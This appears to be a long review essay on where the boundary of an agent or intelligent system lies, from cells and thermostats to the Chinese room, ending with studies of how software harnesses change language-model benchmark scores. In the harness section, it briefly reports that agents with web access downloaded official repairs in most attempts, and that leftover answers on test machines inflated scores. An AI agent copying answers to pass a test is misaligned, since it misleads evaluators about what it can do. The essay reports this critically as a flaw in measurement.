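A living cell has a boundary that follows from how its parts depend on one another, whether or not anyone observes it. The cell's chemical reactions produce its membrane, which would decay without them, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. The reactions also depend on sugar from the surrounding water, but the sugar does not depend on the cell, so it belongs to the environment.

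An agent must be an individual, be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by norms of its own. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it produces the swimming and needs the food to survive.

Most robots fail the first condition. If someone switches off the picking robot and stores it for a year, the arm will still be an arm. Its parts do not make or repair each other, and a technician replaces them when they wear out. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents only because the parts move as a unit and the whole does something a designer finds useful. On their view, the picking robot's identity comes from the people who use it.

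They do not think that only living things can qualify. The processes in the network could be patterns of activity in a nervous system, or habits that survive only because the creature keeps acting on them. They think a robot might also qualify if its own actions benefited or harmed it in a way that affected whether it could carry on. A score set by someone else would not be enough.

It is hard to say how much of this a present-day robot already does. The can-collecting robot from Sutton and Barto's textbook drives back to its charger when its battery is low. Its program needs charge to run, and the battery is recharged only if the program steers the robot to the charger. Taken literally, the definition of an individual seems to include these two processes but exclude the casing and the arm, which would last without them. The robot would probably still not count as an agent, because a designer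 chose its reward.

The definition can also include too much. Suppose the picking robot's earnings pay the technician who repairs it. The robot would eventually stop without the repairs, and the repairs would stop without the earnings, so by the same reasoning the technician's work is part of the robot. To exclude it, someone has to decide which kinds of dependence count, or how quickly a process must run down.

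Barandiaran and colleagues also leave open whether tools belong to the agent, and whether the parts of its surroundings that it regularly maintains do. They allow self-maintaining networks to overlap, so one body could contain a metabolic, an immune and a neural individual made partly of the same material. They write that ideally someone could apply their definition to any natural system almost automatically, but admit that it is not ready for that.

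Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that a stable Markov blanket cannot be a feature of an organism, because living things, unlike machines, constantly destroy and rebuild their boundaries and other parts. This contradicts the common claim that the Markov blanket formula expresses the biologists' idea of a self-made boundary mathematically. A defender could reply that a pattern may last while its material changes, as a whirlpool does. Even so, the formula does not include building or repair, so it cannot distinguish a membrane that a cell keeps rebuilding from a plastic bag.

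### A bacterium and a robot

The tests come closest to giving the same result for simple living things. The table shows the result of each test for a bacterium and the picking robot, assuming neither can learn during its working life.

| Test | Bacterium | Picking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak coupling | A boundary at the membrane | Boundaries at the link to the server and at several links inside the robot |
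| Markov blanket | The membrane, if the variables describe the cell as a whole | The image, the plan or something else, depending on what someone puts inside |
| Adaptation to changed effects | The bacterium together with the evolution that shaped it | The planning program together with its training |
| Self-maintenance | The membrane and what it encloses | No boundary of its own |

Three of the tests put the bacterium's boundary at its membrane, because the membrane lets little through, everything that enters or leaves the cell must cross it, and the cell would fall apart without it. A biologist could change the list of variables a good deal, or study the cell for a minute or an hour, and still find a boundary in the same place. But the robot's casing, which most people would call its boundary, does not appear in the robot's column.

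The adaptation test gives a different result from the others even for the bacterium. If swimming suddenly carried a single bacterium away from food, it would probably keep swimming in the same way, like the thermostat with its cooler, and only later generations might adapt. Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium by itself as an agent, but they would not count a training process, which does nothing to keep itself going. Kenton and colleagues' definition would include the training process but not the single bacterium.

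These tests give good reason to call some boundaries more natural than others, if a natural boundary is one that stays in place under many different questions and descriptions. By this definition, a cell's membrane is more natural than a robot's casing, and a person is a more natural part of a meeting than everyone's heads grouped together. Every test still leaves some choice, because someone must first decide which states, variables or processes it covers. That choice matters much less for a bacterium than for a robot whose language model runs on a rented server.

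## What it means to call a system an agent or intelligent

Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent excludes a thermostat alone but includes a thermostat together with the process that designed it. Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Building on Barandiaran and colleagues, they list four conditions for it: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior choice, so any judgement about agency depends on these four choices, which they call a reference frame.

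They describe the argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work.

### Four claims about a thermostat

The thermostat described earlier turns a furnace on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. Its boundary could enclose the thermostat alone or the furnace and the room as well. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that some of an agent's important quantities change with the boundary, as Jiang showed. There is good evidence for both claims.

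A system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. The thermostat is harder to classify. Its relay moves when the room cools, but it moves at 19 °C because someone built it that way. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' method, whose results depend on which variables an experimenter includes. If the list includes the designers' choice of rule, the furnace signal and the room's temperature, the method can find an agent, because the designers would have chosen a different rule if the signal ran a cooler instead of a furnace. If the list leaves out the temperature, the method finds no agent, because nothing on the list depends on the signal.

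Abel and colleagues correctly claim only that such cases exist. But an experimenter who leaves out the temperature may know less about the thermostat than one who includes it. Two complete descriptions that led to different verdicts would be better evidence that agency is relative.

We can say that any system has a goal if nothing restricts what counts as one. A working thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room between 19 and 21 °C. But Abel and colleagues point out that someone could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of 20 °C, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is consistent with a goal that gives the same reward whatever happens. We need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from these. One, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to credit a system with goals only when doing so helps us understand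 it.

Behaviour alone does not settle what a system's goal is, but Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choice of principle arbitrary. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, also note that anything counts as an agent if its goal may be one that every outcome satisfies equally, and that this description predicts nothing. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its rule for acting would change under some changes to the rest of the system. The rock and the broken thermostat fail this test, and so does the working thermostat, because its relay would follow the same rule with a cooler attached.

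Whether the thermostat adapts depends on what counts as adapting. Its output changes with the temperature, but it applies the same rule every day. A newer model might learn when the household goes to bed and lower its thresholds at night. Even then, someone could say that it follows one fixed rule whose input is the whole history of the house. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. This is a strong reason to think that "adaptive" needs a standard, though two people who disagree about whether the thermostat is adaptive may still agree about everything it will do.

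### Is it still the same object?

A suitcase might weigh 3 kg empty and 15 kg packed, but this doesn't make weight relative, because an empty suitcase and a packed one are different things to weigh. The same objection applies to the thermostat, which is a different object from the thermostat together with its designers. If only the larger object is an agent, moving the boundary changes which object is under discussion, and doesn't show that the same object both is and is not an agent.

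Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of a boundary may seem different in kind from the other three, since it selects which system is under discussion, and that it is natural to conclude that a different boundary gives a different agent. They reply that their argument does not depend on boundaries alone. Even people who agree to discuss only the thermostat must still decide what counts as a source of action, a goal and adaptation.

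This reply only partly succeeds. Two people who disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is tall can usually settle it by saying "tall for a jockey" or "tall for a basketball player". Disagreements about whether a thermostat adapts look much the same. They show that a word needs a standard, which is less surprising than the claim that agency itself is relative. Abel and colleagues expect agency to depend on a frame however it is ultimately defined. But a precise enough definition would include the standards for goals and adaptation, leaving people to choose only the boundary and the variables.

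Researchers have not agreed on a definition of agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) tries to explain agency by how a system initiates its own actions rather than by how useful it is to describe the system as having goals. It still sorts agency into levels and allows for researchers to differ about which level qualifies. So for now, someone who calls a thermostat an agent has to say which system they mean and what standard they are using.

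### Velocity

If a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. A complete statement of velocity has to mention a frame, so there is no further answer to how fast the passenger is "really" moving. Velocity is still a matter of fact. Anyone who says the passenger is moving at 12 metres per second relative to the train is wrong, and we could show this with a stopwatch.

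Agency could be relative in the same way. But physicists have an exact rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another (here, adding 30), and nobody has a comparable rule for agency.

In both cases, not every verdict is consistent with a given frame. Jørgensen and colleagues tested this on five simulated countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. They compared their errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

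| How a country decides | Error of the baseline | Error when each country is an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters face charges for the effect of their votes on others | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% smaller |
| The middle vote wins | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% smaller |
| A citizen picked at random decides | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% larger |

The boundary goes around the country in all three rows, but treating a country as an agent helps in only two of them. The randomness may explain part of the failure in the last row, since it also made the baseline's error nearly four times as large. The result still shows that calling a country an agent can be right or wrong.

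Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some regroupings cannot produce a non-trivial agent. Suppose someone describes several thermostats as one large device. If each thermostat follows a fixed rule, and the new description correctly predicts the effects of interventions without merging any of the readings the device receives, then the device is at most a trivial agent.

### Two definitions of intelligence

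Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency. But two well-known definitions of intelligence depend on a boundary anyway. McCarthy and Hayes call an entity intelligent if it meets four conditions:

1. It has an adequate model of the world, including its own goals and mental processes.
2. It can use this model to work out answers to many different kinds of question.
3. It can get more information from the external world when it needs to.
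4. It can carry out the tasks that its goals require in that world, within the limits of its physical abilities.

Applying these conditions requires first deciding what is external to the system. If the system is only the picking robot's planning program, an instruction from the language model is information from the external world, but if the system also includes the language model, the instruction comes from the system's own model of the world.

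The phrase "physical abilities" raises the same problem. If a robot fails to lift a crate because its motors are too weak, the failure does not count against its intelligence. The motor controller's speed limit on the elbow can be excused in the same way if the entity is the planning program. But if the entity is all of the robot's software, the limit is one of the entity's own rules, and a badly chosen limit may count against its intelligence.

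Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a definition that gives a number. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and distilled them into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because no program can compute K(μ) for every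 environment.

Program lengths depend on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter fix by choosing a "reference machine". For example, in one environment, pressing a left button gives a total reward of 1 and pressing a right button gives nothing. In a second environment, only the right button gives a reward. The program for the first environment is 3 bits long in one language and the program for the second is 6, while in another language the lengths are swapped. The table shows how much the two environments add to each agent's score.

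| Agent | Left-button environment is shorter | Right-button environment is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Always presses right | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Tries both, then keeps to the one that pays, earning 0.9 in either | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Changing the language reverses the order of the two inflexible agents but makes no difference to the one that learns. Legg and Hutter note that such a change alters any program's shortest length by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and performance, but rejects the preference for simple explanations that motivates the weights.

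In the formula, π stands for the agent and μ for the environment, so the boundary lies between them. Legg and Hutter concede that human rewards, such as the pain of touching something hot, are internal and perhaps belong to the agent. But, like Sutton and Barto, they do not let the agent control its own rewards. They suggest that a separate goal system between the agent and the environment would be more accurate, but for simplicity they make it part of the environment.

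Moving the boundary can change the score even when nothing else changes. Suppose a clerk has two minutes to do 20 long multiplications. The clerk would finish only 3 alone, but finishes all 20 with a calculator. If the calculator is part of the environment, pressing its keys is an action and its display is an observation. If it is part of the agent, both are internal. The clerk gets 20 right on either description, but Υ adds up results from many environments. If the agent is the clerk alone, only some of those environments contain a calculator. If the agent includes the calculator, it has one in all of them. The same two minutes of arithmetic are therefore evidence about two different agents, which have different scores.

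### A program and what runs it

A program on a disk does nothing until something runs it. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that for this reason nobody can judge the intelligence of a program by itself. Call the program f₁, the interpreter that runs it f₂, and the body and surroundings in which it pursues its goals f₃. What happens in the world is then

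f₃(f₂(f₁))

A program affects the result only through the interpreter that runs it. Bennett calls the idea that software has an intelligence of its own "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

Suppose a robot has to pick bottles off a moving belt. When its planning program runs on a fast computer, the robot catches 95 bottles out of 100. On a slow computer, the same program works out the same paths, but each bottle has gone by the time the arm arrives. We therefore can't usefully say how good the program is without specifying the computer. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not capture this difference, because in their framework the agent and the environment take turns, so the belt would stand still while the program ran.

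Bennett's formal support comes from a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter about AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI prefers explanations that are short in some language. It is the most intelligent agent by Legg and Hutter's measure if the measure uses the same language, but may not be if the languages differ. This is a weaker argument than the slow computer, because the language determines which environments AIXI expects and which ones count most in the test, rather than running a finished program. Bennett presents the connection as an informal analogy.

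*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) calls a software agent's performance "subjective" because the agent's behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it. The word is misleading, because the number of bottles the robot catches depends on the computer running its software, not on anyone's opinion.

The simplest remedy is to draw the boundary around the program and its computer together. Legg and Hutter's definition already allows this, since their π may be anything that turns a history into actions, including a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Bennett prefers to drop the distinction between agent and environment and describe a mind as one part of the environment. But someone must then choose an "abstraction layer", which Bennett compares to a window onto the part of the environment where thinking happens. One person might choose a window onto a single computer, and another might choose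 a window onto a larger region. Bennett defines an upper limit on intelligence over all possible windows, which does not depend on this choice, but judging a particular robot still requires choosing one.

### The Chinese room

A famous argument about whether computers can understand language is partly about where to draw a system's boundary. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He identifies the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other symbols. His answers look like a native speaker's to the people outside, but he does not understand a word. He has done everything that a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

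The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that much depends on what is supposed to understand. Searle originally targeted the work of Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In the title of a 1978 paper, Schank attributed understanding to the computer, but in the text he attributed it to the program.

The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part of the system that answers the questions. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and according to the reply, it understands Chinese even though the man does not. The reply in effect moves the system's boundary from the man, where Searle drew it, to the whole room.

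Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The man now contains the entire system, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle infers that the system does not understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Otto's case in reverse, since Otto moved his memory out into a notebook.

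The weak point is the inference from the man to a part of him, because a part can do things that the whole person cannot. Jack Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them if asked. David Cole and Ned Block argue that the man who memorised the rules would be more like two people in one head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. If someone asked in Chinese how tall he was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the answers would come from the program and would not describe the man. Asking him in English whether he understands Chinese would therefore reach only the English speaker.

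Cole also argues that the understanding might belong to neither the man nor the room. Suppose one program answers questions in Chinese and Korean, but the answers in each language show different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. The room as a whole cannot be both speakers. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply, running the program creates a new mind distinct from both the man and the whole system.

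Searle anticipated the objection that a second subsystem inside the man does the understanding. He replies that this subsystem knows only that one meaningless shape follows another, and that critics who insist it must understand are assuming what they need to prove. He adds that if having a program between the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since digestion can be described as information processing. He thinks the difference between what has a mind and what does not must be intrinsic to the system and not depend on how an observer sees it.

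McCarthy and Hayes suggest judging whether a part of the world has beliefs by choosing a rule that assigns beliefs to its states. They admit that it is easy to invent a rule that yields any single belief. But they would find it remarkable if one rule gave a system consistent and correct beliefs, and if the system also reasoned from them, observed its surroundings and acted rationally. Nobody has found such a rule for a stomach, so the stomach is less of a problem than it looks. A room that could discuss any subject in Chinese would be a much better candidate, though it could observe little of its surroundings because it receives only writing.

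Another reply that Searle discusses moves the boundary further out, by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle puts the man inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera without his knowing it, and concludes that neither the man nor the robot understands. So Searle and his critics disagree about more than the boundary. The systems reply shows that understanding could belong to something larger than the man, or to something inside him, and having him memorise the rules does not refute this. But the reply does not show that anything in the room understands. To settle that, the two sides would have to agree on what understanding is, and no choice of boundary settles that question. Legg and Hutter set it aside. They count a system as intelligent if the system as a whole performs well in enough environments, and understanding matters to them only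 if it affects performance.

### An answer list, and a system with no inputs

Suppose the clerk with 20 multiplications has a sheet of answers instead of a calculator. The clerk is copying if the sheet is outside the boundary, but if it is inside, the clerk and the sheet form a system that gives 20 correct answers almost at once. This system could not answer a 21st question, while the clerk with the calculator could keep answering new ones. Whoever wrote the sheet did the multiplication, so a system that also included the writer could answer the 21st question.

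Block imagined the same trick on a vast scale, with a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. An alphabet of 30 characters gives about 10¹⁴⁸ possible messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build the table. If someone did, Legg and Hutter, who say they do not care how inefficient such a machine is, would accept it as intelligent if its table worked in a wide enough range of environments. Bennett holds that a look-up table can make accurate predictions without much intelligence, because intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns from examples. The table would also fail McCarthy and Hayes's definition if it contained only replies, since it would not work out its answers from a model of the world. These verdicts differ because the definitions differ, even though the system's boundary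 is the same in each case.

At the opposite extreme, the boundary encloses the whole world. Such a system has no inputs, because there is nothing outside to send them. It cannot meet McCarthy and Hayes's requirement of getting information from an external world. In Legg and Hutter's formula it receives no observations or rewards, so V is undefined. It also cannot adapt its outputs to its inputs, which is Abel and colleagues' fourth condition. These definitions therefore do not apply to the whole world, which is different from saying that it is unintelligent, but they still apply to the people and robots in it.

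Widening a system's boundary often makes the system seem more capable, as when the clerk's system is extended to include a calculator or the person who wrote the answer sheet. But anything added to the system is removed from its environment, and once the system includes all the questions and examiners, nobody outside it is left to test it.

### What follows from the choice of boundary

The argument for naming the system has three premises:

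1. On the definitions of McCarthy and Hayes and of Legg and Hutter, whether something is intelligent depends on how it deals with a world outside it.
2. What is outside it depends on where the boundary is.
3. The same events can involve several systems with different boundaries, and these systems can differ in what they are able to do.
4. Therefore a verdict of intelligence is incomplete until it names its system, since it may be true of one of these systems and false of another.

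To reach the further conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about intelligence, someone would need a fifth premise:

5. If a verdict depends on a choice, no fact can settle it even after someone has made the choice.

Velocity and the clerk are both counterexamples to this premise. Once someone has said whether they mean the clerk alone or the clerk with a calculator, anyone with a stopwatch can find out how many multiplications that system can do in two minutes. People may still disagree about how to define intelligence and how much weight to give arithmetic, but they would disagree about these even if everything in the world had only one possible boundary.

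Searle would object to the first premise as an account of minds, because he thinks having a mind depends on what a system is made of and what its parts can cause, not only on how it responds to its environment. He would still need to say which system he meant. His reply about memorising the rules works only if either both the man and the system inside him understand Chinese or neither does, and his critics' best answer is that they are two different systems.

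## Test scores of a language model and of the software around it

Many tests of language models give the model a task, such as repairing a program, and let it work inside a harness, the software that connects it to its tools and memory. The score depends on both the model and the harness, but leaderboards usually list it under the model's name. In 2026, several groups measured how much such scores change when the same model runs in a different harness.

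### One turn of the loop

A language model on its own turns one text into another. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it remembers nothing from one call to the next. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures, C, U and T, that make up for this. Write s for the state, which includes the history of the work, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. As long as T(s) = 0, the harness repeats three steps:

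context = C(s)

response = model(context)

(observation, next state) = U(s, response)

Suppose the job is to repair a calendar program that prints the wrong dates. C assembles the text the model will see, such as the fault report, a list of tools and the most recent messages. The model responds with a request to run the program's tests. U runs them, records that two fail, and updates the history. T then checks for a reason to stop, such as a signal from the model that the job is finished or an expired time limit. If there is none, the next turn begins.

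Wang and colleagues define an agent as the pair of model and harness. The model's only input is the context, so during a turn it cannot use anything the context leaves out. If the harness shortens a long history and drops the name of the faulty file, even an excellent model will have to find the file again.

People also draw the harness's boundary in different places. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, exclude from the harness the model and what the agent is working on, such as the calendar program. They admit that this boundary is not always sharp, because companies train some models with particular harnesses. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes an inner harness, which is the code and its built-in instructions, from an outer harness of settings and files that users add. Two people who say they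 used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, may therefore have used different harnesses.

### One model, several scores

SWE-bench Pro tests how well agents repair faults in real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 45.9% on it in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took these figures from a leaderboard run by the company Morph for their paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. The 9.5-point difference between the two harnesses is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness.

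The gap is even larger on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine results there for Claude Opus 4.6, ranging from 58.0% to 79.8%. The lowest was in Claude Code, the harness made by the model's own developer, so a developer's harness is not always the best one for its model. But the leaderboard is weak evidence about what causes the gap, because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets, and the harnesses differ in many ways at once.

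Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. They tested seven harnesses with each of three models on 350 software repairs from 43 projects in eight programming languages. Every agent received the same task description and the same one-hour limit per task, and each pair of model and harness attempted the whole test three times. The table shows the percentage of repairs that succeeded.

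| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Gap | Gap without GenericAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5 | 81.7 | 10.2 | 5.6 |

Changing the model within a single harness moved the score by 17.8 to 33.0 points, so on this test the model usually mattered more. A harness called Hermes Agent did best with all three models, and one called GenericAgent did worst. The last column leaves out GenericAgent and a version of it that a program had improved using the test's own tasks, which shrinks the gaps by about half. GenericAgent was also the cheapest harness, at $12 for the whole test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with $36 for Hermes Agent.

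### Handing in the answer

The largest change that Zheng and colleagues measured came from neither the model nor the choice of harness. They ran GLM 5.1 in the harness OpenClaw with two ways of connecting it to the test. With a minimal connection it repaired 19.3% of the faults, and with a full one 71.2%. (An earlier version of their paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%, and put the largest gap between harnesses at 27.4 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, quote those figures.)

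Under the minimal connection, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text that lists the lines to add and remove in a strict format. A wrong line number or a missing line ending can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches failed because of such errors. Under the full connection, the model edited the files directly and the test's software produced the patch, and fewer than 1.5% of patches failed. The 19.3% therefore mostly reflected GLM 5.1's difficulty writing patches by hand rather than its ability to repair software.

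Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in medical work. They tested five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient histories. For these two kinds of task, they measured how often each harness gave any answer and how accurate it was on the questions that every harness answered. Accuracy on those questions usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the answer rate differed by as much as 0.54. With one model, the harness ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations.

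In a separate experiment, the model had to find its tools through a search function. It found the right tool but called it by name, and the harness rejected the call because it required a different form. This happened in 95 of 96 attempts at the calculations with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model processed three times as much text as usual and got the same score.

An interface can also give an agent access to the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the projects on their test computers still contained later versions of the code, including the official repairs. When they removed these, the score of Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points. Liu and Han first ran some tests with web access, and the agent downloaded the official repair in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models. They discarded those runs and cut off the web. When an agent copies a repair, its score is weak evidence of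 how well it can fix faults that nobody has repaired yet.

### When the better model depends on the harness

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five harnesses between 7 November and 2 December 2026. The 100 tasks are everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right place in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. The others failed mostly because the agents did not name the files they had relied on. The table gives the pass rates of four leading models in percent.

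| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |

GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and loses to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Each score comes from 900 attempts, so chance would rarely move a score by more than three or four points. The two OpenAI models' poor results in Claude Code are therefore probably not due to chance, though Koc and colleagues did not fully separate the effect of a harness from that of the online service it used to reach the model.

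Another reversal comes from *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026), in which agents turn films into games. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 51.3 to 44.7 in DeepSeek's harness and lost by 39.7 to 45.4 in Codex, though this comparison used only eight films. Other rankings hold in every harness tested. On the 85 engineering tasks of *PLE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3 and 50.6 across seven harnesses, and Gemini 4 Argon scored between 31.1 and 43.2. Opus 5.5 also graded some of the answers, which might have helped it a little.

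### Dividing the variation

An example with made-up numbers shows how a reversal affects the idea of a model's score. Two models, A and B, each take a test twice, once in harness X and once in harness Y.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76, 70 | 52, 46 | 61 |
| Model B | 56, 50 | 68, 62 | 59 |
| Average | 63 | 57 | 60 |

On average, A is 20 points better than B in X and 16 points worse in Y. Statisticians divide each score into five parts:

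score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun deviation

Model A scored 76 in one of its two runs in harness X. The overall average is 60. A's average is 1 point above that, so the model effect is 1, and X's average is 3 points above it, so the harness effect is 3. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 64, but A's two runs in X average 73. The extra 9 points are the interaction, which measures how much better A scores in X than expected from their separate averages. The rerun deviation is the 3 points by which the run that scored 76 exceeded the average of the two runs.

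Squaring the four effects gives 1, 9, 81 and 9, which add up to 100. The squares are the same for all eight runs, so the model accounts for 1% of the variation, the harness for 9%, the interaction for 81% and reruns for 9%.

A's average is 2 points higher than B's when both harnesses count equally, but a company that does three quarters of its work in Y would average 55 with A and 62 with B. Without the interaction, A would beat B by 2 points in either harness, and so under any weighting. Each model's score would still depend on the harness, but A's lead would stay the same, so a researcher could report it without naming the harness. With a large interaction, no single difference between the models holds across harnesses, and a score for A alone depends on how someone chose and weighted the harnesses.

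Wang and colleagues divided the variation in their medical results in this way. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and reruns for 18%. The next table compares these shares with those calculated from other studies' published averages. Those averages do not separate the interaction from reruns, so the table combines the two.

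| Scores | Model | Harness | Interaction and reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 5 models in 5 harnesses | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 3 models in 6 harnesses | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Koc and colleagues, 18 models in 5 harnesses | 94% | under 1% | 5% |
| Koc and colleagues, the 5 best models only | 19% | 40% | 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models in 3 harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |

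The two rows for Koc and colleagues come from the same experiment. Adding 13 weaker models raises the model's share from 19% to 94%, although no agent's score changes. The shares therefore depend on which models and harnesses are included, and nobody can say in general whether the model or the harness matters more. A buyer choosing among the five best models has good reason to worry about the harness, but the model is the first concern for a buyer who might pick one of the weakest.

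The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who picked three models close together on a coding leaderboard and built three harnesses, ranging from a bare loop to one that checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. On 100 software repairs, changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. Switching harnesses also reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons, which covered each pair of models in each pair of harnesses. But some of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one attempt out of 200.

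### Running the same harness again

To find out whether such a difference means anything, an experimenter can run the same agent again and see how much its score changes. Liu and Han did this with seven models in three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks were software repairs from the test SWE-bench Verified. For any two runs, they counted the tasks that the agent solved in one run and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median results were:

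| Change between the two runs | Tasks with a different result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| Harness | 13% |
| Model | 26% |

Switching harnesses therefore changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hardest tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Liu and Han also compared pairs of harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks, using four of the models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

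A single run can mislead even on the larger set. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run, its scores with the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant gap by the usual test. A researcher who had done only the second run could have published that gap as an effect of the harness.

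Liu and Han did find large effects in particular pairs of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because this model sometimes wrote responses longer than the limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode does not, and 34 of its attempts ended that way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. No harness was better on average, so these effects are interactions between model and harness.

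The effect of the harness on cost also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code sends longer instructions with every step and keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was the most expensive of the three harnesses. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

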